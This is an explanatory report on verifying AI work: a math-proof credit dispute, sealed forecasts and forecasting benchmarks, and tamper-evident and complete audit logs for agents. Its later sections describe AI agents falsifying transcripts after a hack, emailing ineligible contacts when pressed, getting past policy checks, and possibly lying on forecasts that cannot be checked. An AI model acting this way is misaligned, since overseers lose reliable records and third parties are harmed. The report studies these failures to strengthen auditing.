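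Twelve hours earlier, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced related results with Levent Alpöge, who works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic. They had used several companies' AI models to prove blowup for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, again with a smooth outside force. Both teams published versions of their proofs for Lean, a program that checks every step, so readers don't have to trust either team about the mathematics. TNW's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* makes this point about OpenAI's result. The dispute is about where OpenAI's ideas came from.

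Buckmaster says he and Alpöge had their Euler result by August 15 and had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout the project. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, he believes OpenAI heard of their progress and took up the same approach, which almost nobody else was using. He asked OpenAI staff whether their model had trained on the Codex sessions or had access to them. In his account, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, they said the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training. He added, "I do not know whether our data was used", and said he was not accusing anyone.

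OpenAI gives a different account. It says it began work on September 1 after hearing rumors that two Millennium problems had been solved, and only later realized that the rumors were about Buckmaster and Alpöge. Its agents first solved a version of the Euler problem with no outside force, then reached the Navier–Stokes proof on September 5. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. It acknowledges that the pair were first to solve the Euler problem with an outside force.

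The two sides also disagree about a call on September 6. Buckmaster says that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship, and asked "Why would you ruin your career?" when Buckmaster threatened to go public. In TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck denies ever asking to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work, and says he and Buckmaster were discussing whether Buckmaster could be lead author on a rewrite of OpenAI's proof. Bubeck apologized for the remark about Buckmaster's career. No independent process has tested either account.

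#### What sealed drafts and prompts could have settled

If Buckmaster and Alpöge had timestamped a hash of their draft in August, they could have proved they had it then without publishing it. OpenAI already accepts that they were first on the forced Euler problem, so a timestamp would have changed little about credit for that result. But Quanta Magazine reports that the pair announced early after word reached OpenAI, and that Buckmaster apologized for the quality of one paper. A timestamp might have let them spend longer on the writing.

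Sealing would have mattered more for work that Alpöge and Buckmaster had not released. In a post reproduced in eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), Alpöge wrote, after reading some of OpenAI's proof, that it looked closer to another Euler proof that he and Buckmaster had. If they had sealed that proof before September, they could open it now, and other mathematicians could compare it with OpenAI's knowing that they had not written it afterwards.

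OpenAI could have committed to its prompts and the agents' messages as they were produced. The agents sent 4.9 million messages across all the problems they attempted. If OpenAI had built a Merkle tree of these messages and timestamped its root, it could later use about 23 hashes to prove that any one message was in the collection. This would help with the dispute over how much people guided the agents. Bubeck told Alpöge that the proof had needed "very little human input", which Buckmaster says turned out to be untrue. In its own account, OpenAI describes staff assigning different versions of the problem to different groups, moving agents to Navier–Stokes after the Euler success, and using Codex to pass useful ideas between groups.

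OpenAI offered to show the pair all of its prompts. The pair would have needed earlier seals to tell whether anyone had edited the prompts since, and even seals would not have shown whether any were missing. A prompt timestamped September 1 does not prove that nobody at OpenAI had tried the problem in August.

#### What they could not have settled

No seal on a draft or a prompt could show whether the pair's data had influenced OpenAI's model through training. On September 8, OpenAI called this unlikely but said it could not "rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. The next day, according to Smithsonian Magazine, it told *The New York Times* that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, including through training. Those two months include the August breakthrough but not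 the whole collaboration, which lasted almost a year according to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026).

OpenAI also said that it had been training the new model since August 28. Buckmaster took this as an admission that the training data came from after his result. But the date training started does not show when the data was collected or whose it was.

The similarity between the proofs is not strong evidence either. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. But both teams relied heavily on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. The agents could have arrived at a similar method with or without the drafts. An unusual error or step that appeared only in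 the unpublished drafts and OpenAI's proof would be much stronger evidence.

According to TNW, the most helpful facts would be which OpenAI products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on that data, and whether the company will release its agents' logs. Live Science could not establish whether Buckmaster had a business or a personal account. The account type could matter a great deal because OpenAI may train on personal Codex content unless the user opts out, but excludes business accounts by default, according to the anonymous newsletter Popular AI (2026) in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*.

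The account settings or OpenAI's data records would answer Buckmaster's question about training if they showed that the drafts never entered it, directly or through derived data. Proving this to outsiders requires checks on the training process itself. If the drafts did enter training, OpenAI would have to train a comparable model without them and see whether it still found the proof, which would be extremely expensive. Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation into how OpenAI's work began.

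## Sealed forecasts and the track record of an AI forecaster

The Navier–Stokes dispute is about whether OpenAI's model learned from other people's unpublished work. Forecasts of future events avoid that question, because nobody knows the outcome when the forecaster commits to a prediction. Once the outcome is public, anyone can score the forecast against it. An AI system that makes hundreds of such forecasts builds a track record that strangers can check.

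Researchers can wait months or years to score a sealed forecast. They therefore often run a *backtest*, in which they ask a model to predict, as of some past date, events whose outcomes are already known. They can score a backtest immediately, but the model may have access to the answers.

### How tests on past events leak the answer

Leaks can come from the training data. Developers state a cutoff date for this data, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns that it may include later information. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 answered that there was no public record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the prompt gave the cutoff as November 2023, the same model gave the correct date, November 15. This may have been a guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a visit.

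Search engines also leak information about later events, even if every page carries the right date, because today's engines rank old pages using what people have since found important. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results restricted to dates before 2020 and got pages about US politics near the top, although the date had no strong link to politics until the Capitol riot of 2021.

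The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. Suppose a backtest run in 2025 includes a question from 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" A model that can infer the year of the backtest can also infer that the answer is "no", because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and a "yes" could not have been confirmed by 2025. Paleka and colleagues found flaws of this kind in at least 3.8% of one published set of questions and at least 10% of another.

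Testers usually look for leaks by comparing a model's scores before and after its cutoff. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tried this comparison on five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. The models couldn't have memorized the outcomes, but four still did significantly better on the older questions, which testers take as a sign of leakage. Models know more about the period close to their cutoff, so their forecasts get worse for later events even when nothing has leaked. Zhang and Stadie prove that testers can't distinguish this effect from memorization using only forecasts and outcomes, however many questions they add.

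A small leak can greatly inflate a model's score. Suppose leaked information moves a forecast halfway to the true outcome. The error halves, so the squared error, which most tests use, falls by 75%, compared with 100% if the model had memorized the answer.

To measure the inflation, a tester needs outside information, such as a second model whose training data can't contain the answers. A tester can also close off one kind of leak. According to Epoch AI's description of *BTF-3*, agents forecast 1,907 resolved questions while searching a frozen snapshot of the internet. This prevents them from looking up the answers but can't remove anything a model learned in training.

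### From commitment to score in Foresight Arena

Sealed forecasts of events that haven't happened yet avoid all of these leaks. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a benchmark that collects such forecasts on Polygon, a public blockchain. Its yes-or-no questions come from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. Smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain, run each round of about seven questions.

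1. **Commitment.** The agent chooses a probability for each question and submits a salted hash of the round number and its probabilities.
2. **Deadline.** The contract stops accepting commitments, and the benchmark stores Polymarket's prices at that moment for comparison.
3. **Reveal.** The agent publishes its probabilities and salt. The contract recomputes the hash and records the forecast if it matches.
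4. **Resolution.** After the reveal deadline, anyone can make the contract read the outcomes from the Gnosis Conditional Token Framework, the system that Polymarket uses to settle bets. The contract skips unresolved questions.
5. **Score.** The contract compares each probability with the outcome.

A verifier can check the organizers' arithmetic by repeating every step from public data, but still has to trust the outcomes Polymarket reports. Paleka and colleagues note that the site has repeatedly settled questions wrongly or controversially.

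The hash also leaves out the agent's own address, so agents could copy one another's commitments unless the contract rejects duplicates.

### A score that rewards honest probabilities

Foresight Arena uses the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and picking probabilities at random averages about 0.33.

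A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they actually hold. Call that probability *q*. The expected Brier score is then:

```
q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)
```

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. The share of correct answers is not strictly proper, because a forecast of 51% counts the same as one of 99%.

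This proof covers a forecaster's expected score, not its chance of winning a contest. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a forecaster answering many questions in September 2024 about US policy in 2025. An honest forecaster would average over both possible results of the presidential election. A forecaster trying to top the leaderboard would do better to pick a winner and answer every question as if that result were certain. This strategy has about an even chance of producing an outstanding score. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted to choosing answers "to maximize my probability of winning". Testing forecasters over several separate periods makes this gamble less attractive.

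Brier scores also depend on how hard the questions are, so Nechepurenko and Shuvalov compare each agent with the market. If *b* is the market price, read as a probability, the agent's edge (their "Alpha Score") on a question is:

```
edge = (b − x)² − (p − x)²
```

Suppose the price is 60%, the agent forecasts 80%, and the event happens. The edge is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. An agent that copies the price always has an edge of zero.

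### How many predictions it takes to show an edge

A single question says little about skill. The edge takes one of two values depending on the outcome, and these differ by 2(*p* − *b*), so its variance is 4*q*(1 − *q*)(*p* − *b*)². Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use this to work out how many predictions, *n*, give an 80% chance of detecting a true edge, with a 5% chance of a false positive:

```
n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 4q(1 − q)(p − b)² / edge²
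```

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. If events are 50% likely and the agent differs from the market by 15 percentage points, the formula becomes *n* = 0.139/edge².

| True edge over the market | Predictions needed | Rounds of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | about 350 | 50 |
| 0.01 | about 1,390 | 199 |
| 0.005 | about 5,570 | 796 |

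Even an edge of 0.02 is hard to achieve, because an agent whose probabilities were exactly right would have an expected edge of only 0.0225 at that distance from the market. The formula also assumes that questions are independent, so a round with several questions about one election provides less evidence than a round of the same length with independent questions.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov illustrate the method with 50 rounds and about 350 predictions per agent. They explain in the results section that these results come from a computer simulation, although they describe them in the introduction as coming from the blockchain. The five simulated agents are named after models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Zhipu, but those models made none of the forecasts. Results from the live benchmark are due in a later version.

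The simulated agents had Brier scores from 0.1945 to 0.2072, against 0.1995 for the market (lower is better). The best agent beat the market by 0.0049, with a standard error of 0.0036, and no agent beat it by a significant margin. Random guessing scored 0.3384, which was worse than the market by 7.24 standard errors. A record of 350 predictions is therefore long enough to identify random guessing easily, but too short to show that a good forecaster is better than the market. The simulation based three of the agents on the true probabilities, and all three scored slightly better than the market, so their small edges were probably real.

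### Can an owner show only the best record?

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov claim that the blockchain gives each agent a record that "cannot be selectively reported". This is largely true of a single address, since its owner can't delete old commitments, but an owner with many addresses can still report only the one with the best record. Anyone can register an address, and the organizers' submission service pays the transaction fees.

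The service accepts one commitment and one reveal per agent per round. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov call this "Sybil resistance", meaning protection against one person posing as many, but the limit doesn't stop one owner from using several agents. Requiring a deposit for each agent would make extra agents more expensive, but they mention deposits only as future work.

An owner with extra identities could make the election gamble safe by having one agent assume a Republican win and another a Democratic win, then advertising whichever guessed right.

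An agent can also choose not to reveal its forecast if early news suggests that a round is going badly, and Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe no penalty for this. The unopened commitment stays visible, so a verifier can count it and apply a penalty. Treating the missing forecast as 50% would be too lenient, because an agent that gave 90% to an event that then didn't happen could improve its score on that question from 0.81 to 0.25 by not revealing the forecast. Giving every missing forecast the worst possible score, 1, removes the incentive to withhold it.

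Agents can also choose to enter only the rounds that suit them. Metaculus, a forecasting site that runs tournaments for AI systems, discourages this by ranking entrants on the sum of their scores instead of the average. In its spring 2026 tournament, two bots had averages good enough for the top five but answered only 51 and 137 of the 297 questions. They finished 41st and 21st.

A buyer could rely more on a Foresight Arena record if the owner had publicly named one address before its first round and the buyer counted every round since, including those the agent skipped and those where it never opened its sealed forecast.

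### How well AI systems forecast in 2026

The best-known live comparison of AI and human forecasters is ForecastBench, a benchmark of unresolved questions run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It compares models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that, at an earlier stage of the benchmark, the best model was GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better).

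By July 2026, several AI systems had likely caught up with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A test comparing the accuracy of the top system, from Cassi AI, with that of the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data were compatible with equal accuracy or a modest difference either way.

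The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, and the institute warns that its statistical adjustment for the time gap becomes less reliable as the gap grows. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute accepts the underlying point and planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026.

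Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and participants can see an earlier market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested 527 entries on these questions and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, with edges of 0.022 and 0.017. Both edges were significant without the correction, and Dominus considers it fair to omit it for these two because others had singled them out before the analysis.

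ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without seeing the price and 68.1 with it, on an index where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. A good absolute score on these questions may therefore show little forecasting skill, which is the reason to measure the edge.

Metaculus hides its professional forecasters' answers from the bots. In the second quarter of 2025, its team of top bots trailed the professionals by an average of 20 points per question. The gap fell to 1.25 points in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points that summer, far too small to be significant, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

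### From a good record to an honest forecaster

A long record with no missing rounds can show that a forecaster is *calibrated*, meaning that events it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecast that gives each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone pick out the likely winners. A good edge over the market is evidence that a forecaster can do that too.

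Both findings apply to questions similar to those tested. In a count that Paleka and colleagues reproduce, more than half of ForecastBench's 6,402 questions concerned security and defense, and nearly all of those came from one database of armed conflicts. A good record on those questions would be weak evidence that a forecaster can predict the results of drug trials. The record also belongs to whoever holds the agent's signing key, and a signature doesn't show whether the same model made every forecast, or whether a model made them at all.

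A good forecasting record is much weaker evidence of honesty than of accuracy. The Brier score can't show whether a bad forecast was a lie or a mistake, and the proof that honest reporting is optimal assumes that the forecaster cares only about its score. If an agent puts an event at 10% but reports 60% because its owner profits from the false forecast, its expected Brier score on that question rises by (0.6 − 0.1)², or 0.25. Averaged over 350 predictions, the increase is about 0.0007, a fifth of the standard error of the best agent's edge in the simulation. One lie at a decisive moment would be too small to distinguish from noise in the average, and a good record would make people more likely to believe it.

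Some forecasts are never tested. A developer might ask an agent how likely a new product is to cause a serious accident if released. If the agent says 40% and the developer cancels the release, nobody finds out whether the forecast was good. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges for AI systems that already match top humans on ordinary questions.

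An agent can often tell which of its answers the public will be able to check. It could report honestly on elections and interest rates but lie about whether it followed its instructions during a private task. Even a perfect forecasting record could not expose that lie, because it covers only answers the public can check, not a random sample of all the agent's answers. Checking the agent's claim about the private task requires a record of the task itself.

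## Logs that reveal later changes

An agent's record of a private task is good evidence only if nobody could have changed it afterwards without leaving a trace. A *tamper-evident log* lets anyone who holds an earlier fingerprint of the log detect changes, though it doesn't prevent them.

### From a chain to a tree

The simplest tamper-evident log is a *hash chain*. As in Haber and Stornetta's linked timestamps, each new link is the hash of the previous link and the new entry, so the last link is a fingerprint of the whole log. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, proves that two different logs can't end in the same link unless someone has found two different inputs with the same hash, which is infeasible in practice. For two logs of equal length, the proof works backwards from the shared last link to the last step where the inputs differ,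 where two different inputs must have produced the same hash.

Chains are slow to check because an auditor who holds the last link of a million-entry log has to recompute a million links to confirm the first entry. Large logs often use a Merkle tree instead. The operator adds new entries at the right-hand edge and regularly signs a *tree head*, which contains the root, the number of entries and the time. An *inclusion proof* shows that a record belongs to the tree, and for a million entries it needs at most 20 hashes.

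A *consistency proof* shows that a newer log begins with all the entries of an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose an auditor kept the root when the mail gateway at Zhao's invented firm had logged three deliveries, and the log now has seven. With the same labels as in the earlier four-record tree, the two roots are:

```
Old root = hash(H12 + H3)
New root = hash(H1234 + H567)
```

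The gateway sends the auditor H3, H4, H12 and H567.

1. The auditor hashes H12 with H3 and checks that the result is the old root.
2. The auditor hashes H3 with H4 to get H34, then H12 with H34 to get H1234.
3. The auditor hashes H1234 with H567 and checks that the result is the new root.

Both roots depend on H12 and H3, so the first three records must be the same in both logs. The auditor doesn't need to read any of them. *RFC 9162*, an internet specification by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, includes this example and shows that a consistency proof for a million entries needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

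### Why an outsider must hold a tree head

Consistency proofs are useless to someone who has only the current tree head. Suppose Zhao's firm wants to hide the unapproved email to the press address. An employee with access to both the gateway's database and its signing key could delete the record, recompute the tree and sign the new root. Every inclusion proof from the altered log would then be valid. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, acknowledge this weakness in the signed log they built for their company, Aurite AI. Only someone who had exported an earlier copy of the log would have evidence of the rewrite.

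If an auditor holds a tree head from before the deletion, the firm can't produce a valid consistency proof between that head and a later one. The auditor can also convince other people that the firm altered the log, because the firm signed both heads. But a tree head protects only the entries that existed when the firm signed it. If the auditor collects one every Friday, the firm has up to a week to alter new entries unnoticed.

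A dishonest operator could also keep two logs from the start and show the auditor the one without the press email. Entries would only ever be added to each log, so consistency proofs would work for both. Kao calls the theorem about chains "non-equivocation", but it shows only that two different logs can't have the same last link, and these two would have different ones. Laurie and colleagues warn that a log's operator can get around their checks by showing different versions to different people. They conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party, and they leave remedies to other work.

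People can detect this trick by comparing tree heads. Two signed heads with the same number of entries but different roots prove that the operator signed two versions. Independent parties called *witnesses* can make this comparison routinely. Each witness remembers the last head it saw and countersigns a new one only after checking a consistency proof. If verifiers accept only heads signed by three of five witnesses, any two accepted heads have at least one witness in common, so the operator can't get two versions accepted unless a witness breaks the rules.

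### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency applies these methods to the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Certification authorities issue these certificates, and a browser accepts them from any authority it trusts. In 2011, attackers used the keys of one authority, the Dutch company DigiNotar, to issue hundreds of certificates, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). The public logs are a response to that attack.

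1. The authority submits each new certificate to logs that several independent organizations run.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp as a receipt.
3. Many browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with proof of submission to at least two logs.
4. Outside monitors download the new entries and look for certificates that a website's owner did not request.

The logs let a website's owner find out about a bad certificate, though they don't stop an authority from issuing one. The monitors' copies also expose later deletions. Anyone who has a signed timestamp can request an inclusion proof, and a failure to provide one is evidence that the log has malfunctioned or its operator has cheated.

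Public logs reveal a problem only if someone checks the entries. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service, without permission. Fina had submitted them to the public logs, but Cloudflare, which operates such logs and a monitoring service, learned of them only when outsiders reported them in September 2025. Its monitor did not send alerts about certificates for numerical addresses, and Cloudflare had not turned on alerts for all its own domains because there were too many to review. It therefore had almost no chance of detecting the problem itself, although the logs had preserved the evidence for 18 months. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

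A log can fail a check even when its operator is honest. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counted 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. Four logs signed inconsistent tree heads, as a dishonest operator might, but Ayer traces these to mistakes such as reusing a key for a test log or botching a recovery. In *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, Ayer (2021) describes a log that became unusable, without affecting web users, when a single bit flipped, probably because of a hardware error or a cosmic ray.

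Running a public log can also be expensive. Let's Encrypt (2025), a certificate authority, now issues more certificates in a day than existed in 2013. It announced that it would close its original logs by February 28, 2026, and use a newer design that handles this volume better.

### Proving that an entry is absent

An ordinary log stores entries in order of arrival, so a verifier has to read the whole log to confirm that an entry is absent. A *non-membership proof* confirms this with much less data, but it requires a sorted tree.

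Suppose the firm numbers its emails, and its authorization server commits to a sorted list of the emails that have a grant. To prove that email 4110 has none, the server provides inclusion proofs for emails 4107 and 4112. The verifier checks both proofs against the committed root and confirms that the two entries are next to each other, for example at positions 58 and 59. Because the list is sorted, 4110 would have to be between them, so it isn't in the list. With a million entries, the two inclusion proofs contain at most 40 hashes.

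The verifier also has to know that the list is sorted, because otherwise 4110 could be elsewhere in it. An auditor can check the whole list once. Alternatively, the tree can reserve a fixed place for every possible number, so that the proof shows that 4110's place is empty.

This proves absence, but only from the set that the server committed to. Zhao's firm could sort the grants that survived its storage migration and prove that none of them covers the third email, but someone might have approved that email during the lost hour. The proof also can't rule out a grant that the server never recorded.

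If OpenAI had committed to a sorted list of hashes of its training documents, it could have proved in the Navier–Stokes dispute that the hash of Buckmaster and Alpöge's draft was not on the list. The proof would have ruled out only an exact copy, and outsiders would still have needed evidence that the list was complete.

### What an agent's log should contain

An outsider should be able to tell from an entry what the agent did and who allowed it. For the approved email at Zhao's firm, the entry might contain:

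| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Position and time | Entry 812, 10:02:14 | Shows the order of events and any gaps |
| Model | Name and exact version | Connects the action to a system that someone tested |
| Tool call | Send email | Shows what kind of action the agent took |
| Arguments | Recipient and hash of the attachment | Allows comparison with the grant and the gateway's log |
| Authorization | Grant number and the server's signature | Shows who allowed the action |
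| Policy | Version 3 and the hash of its text | Shows which rules applied |
| Result | Accepted by the gateway | Separates attempts from completed actions |
| Previous link | Hash | Exposes later changes |

Each record needs the action's arguments because permission to send email, for example, usually depends on the recipient and the contents. It also needs the policy version because definitions change. Oswal and Cadeddu keep every version of each action's definition and link each record to the version in force at the time, so a later reader can tell what the action's name meant.

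Some of these fields contain private data. Kao stores fixed-size hashes so that an entry's length doesn't reveal, for example, that it concerns a medical image. Short or predictable fields, such as a recipient's address, also need a salt.

The authorization is stronger evidence if the agent could not have written it. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to release new software. A central service gives the request a random identifier. Separate services for testing, code review and security scanning then sign statements that include this identifier and an expiry time. The central service checks the signatures and applies a fixed policy, such as requiring at least two approvals and no serious security flaws. It logs the decision with the signed statements, so anyone with access can repeat the check. The agent can't forge the statements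 or reuse them for another release. However, the testing service might sign a false result, and an agent might pursue a harmful goal through steps that are each permitted.

The time and model version in a log entry may have no independent evidence behind them. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype whose log records whatever model name, user name and time the calling software supplies. An outside tree head can show that an entry existed by a certain date, but confirming which model ran requires other evidence, such as hardware attestation.

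### When a decision counts as recorded

Computers often hold new data in memory before writing it to permanent storage. If the machine crashes after an agent sends an email but before the record of that email is written, the record is lost. To prevent this, the software can wait for the storage device to confirm that it has saved the record before letting the agent act.

Beshane measured how much waiting for storage slows decisions. The prototype returns a signed receipt for each decision, showing whether the record has reached storage. On one Apple computer with four worker threads, the median decision took 0.14 milliseconds without the wait and 16 milliseconds with it. Throughput fell from about 27,000 decisions a second to 240. Adding workers didn't help, because the software writes records one at a time to keep them in order. A 16-millisecond delay is negligible for an agent that takes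 seconds to choose an action, but thousands of busy agents could not share one such log.

Storing a record protects it from a crash but not from the operator, who could restore an older copy of the log and discard every later record. A customer who kept a receipt could then demand the missing record. Certificate logs have accidentally omitted records too. In six of the 23 failures that Ayer counted, a log issued a signed timestamp for a certificate and then failed to add the certificate. Ayer recommends that logs issue the timestamp only after signing and storing a new tree head.

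Before any irreversible action, an agent's software could follow the same rule and also wait until an outside witness has the tree head. The cryptography adds little delay. Beshane's prototype built and signed a tree of 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds.

### A simulated firm with and without a log

Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, tested an agent at a fictional Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff. The agent had to email quarterly updates to existing clients who were professional investors and had agreed to marketing. Of the firm's 415 contacts, 14 qualified. In each run, a simulated manager sent six messages pressing for more recipients but never told the agent to contact anyone ineligible.

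When the agent's instructions stated the three conditions, it emailed ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs. When the instructions said only that it helped with client communications and reports, it did so in 13 of 15, reaching 220 people in one run. Voroshilov then added four controls to the vague version: a stated purpose, limits on the contact search, a check before each email, and a log of what the agent was allowed to do and what it did. With all four, the agent emailed no ineligible people in 15 runs.

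Voroshilov reports that the log did not change behavior. The experiment did not test this separately, because every version with controls included the log, but a log that only records events cannot directly block an email. The log was useful as evidence because the firm could use it to show a regulator which contacts the agent had searched for, which of them it had emailed, and when it had refused the manager's requests. Without it, the firm could have shown only a folder of sent emails, each of which looked correct on its own because the violation was in who received it.

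The searches revealed much more than the emails did. Even when the conditions were stated, the agent searched beyond the eligible clients in all 15 runs, and one search returned 213 ineligible people. A log of only completed actions would have left out most of this. A regulator relying on the fuller log would still need an outside copy of its tree heads, or would have to trust that the firm had not edited it.

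### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

Some developers will be legally required to build logging into their systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk AI systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and oversee its operation.

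The article lists minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The article doesn't mention hashes, signatures or copies held by outsiders.

A 2026 amendment postponed these duties from August 2, 2026, because standards and national authorities were not ready. Under the adopted text from the Council of the EU (2026), the part of the Act that contains Article 12 will apply from December 2, 2027, to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification and hiring, and from August 2, 2028, to high-risk AI covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists the amendment as in force.

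Under the amended rules, high-risk systems in use before these dates generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design stays the same.

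## Showing that nothing is missing from a log

An intact log can still omit an event that matters. If the agent at Zhao's invented firm sends an email without logging it, the hash chain joins the entries on either side of the gap, every signature is valid, and the log still matches any tree head that an outsider holds. Tamper-evident logs provide *integrity*, which means that nobody has changed the entries since they were logged, but not *completeness*, which means that every relevant event has an entry. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes such a log for AI agents, lists completeness as a non-goal.

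### How events go missing

Some events go missing because of ordinary software faults. In July 2025, Zack Korman, the technology chief of a software startup, noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, sometimes read a file without leaving a trace in the customer's audit log. He describes the discovery in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. According to heise online's *AI assistant*, asking Copilot to summarize a document without linking to it was enough to produce an empty log entry. A customer investigating a leak could have wrongly concluded from the log that nobody had opened the file through Copilot. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* dates the fix to August 17, 2025, and adds that Microsoft reportedly chose not to notify customers.

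Logging software can also lose records when several processes write to one log at the same time. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) found that 9.66% of the records disappeared without warning when two processes did this, and 31.32% when eight did. A hash chain computed over the surviving records would have passed every check. Writing records one at a time, as Beshane's prototype does, prevents this loss but limits how many decisions the log can record per second.

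Agents sometimes falsify records on purpose. After OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

A log can also record an action but leave out what an auditor needs to judge it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) separately measures how many of an agent's actions appear in the record and how many of the required details are preserved for each one. In its example, a policy check blocks an agent's first email. The agent changes the text, tries again, gets a person's approval and sends the email. If the log shows only the final email, the auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the policy from the start or found a way around it.

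If an agent tries to send an email and is blocked, but the log has no entry for the attempt, the log looks the same as if the agent had never tried. Nian and colleagues suggest that agents may need to log when each phase of a task begins and ends, so that an auditor can distinguish a phase that never happened from one that happened but wasn't recorded. They consider this an open problem.

### What it takes to support or refute a claim

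In Zhao's method, an auditor who has agreed on the policy, scope, records and decision rule reaches one of three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy:

- *contradicted*, if the records establish that at least one action covered by the claim broke the policy
- *supported*, if there is evidence that the records capture every such action, and each one complied
- *undecidable* otherwise, in which case the auditor names the missing record

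Such a claim is much easier to refute than to support. One proven violation refutes it, no matter how many other records the firm has lost. To prove that the email to the press address was a violation, the auditor needs the authorization server's log to be complete only for the period in which someone could have approved that email. Supporting the claim would require a matching grant for every delivery in March and evidence that no email left without a delivery record.

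Matching grants to deliveries can't support the claim if an email could leave without changing any independent record. Zhao proves this by extending the argument about the agent's log alone. Suppose the claim is true for March. Now imagine the same month with one extra, unapproved email, which the agent leaves out of its log and sends by a route that no independent record covers. All the records are the same in both versions, so a rule that returned "supported" for the first would wrongly return it for the second.

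Stronger seals on the agent's log can't show that nothing is missing, because they protect only the entries that the agent wrote. Similarly, if only the agent's own software recorded that a person approved an email, the auditor can't rule out that nobody did, because the software could have produced the same record without an approval.

The proof shows that independent coverage is necessary, but not that it is sufficient. In Zhao's model, independent writers accurately record everything that passes through them, and the audited party may leave out actions but never invents them. In practice, independent writers can miss or misrecord things, and the audited party can invent actions.

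### Three log entries and four deliveries

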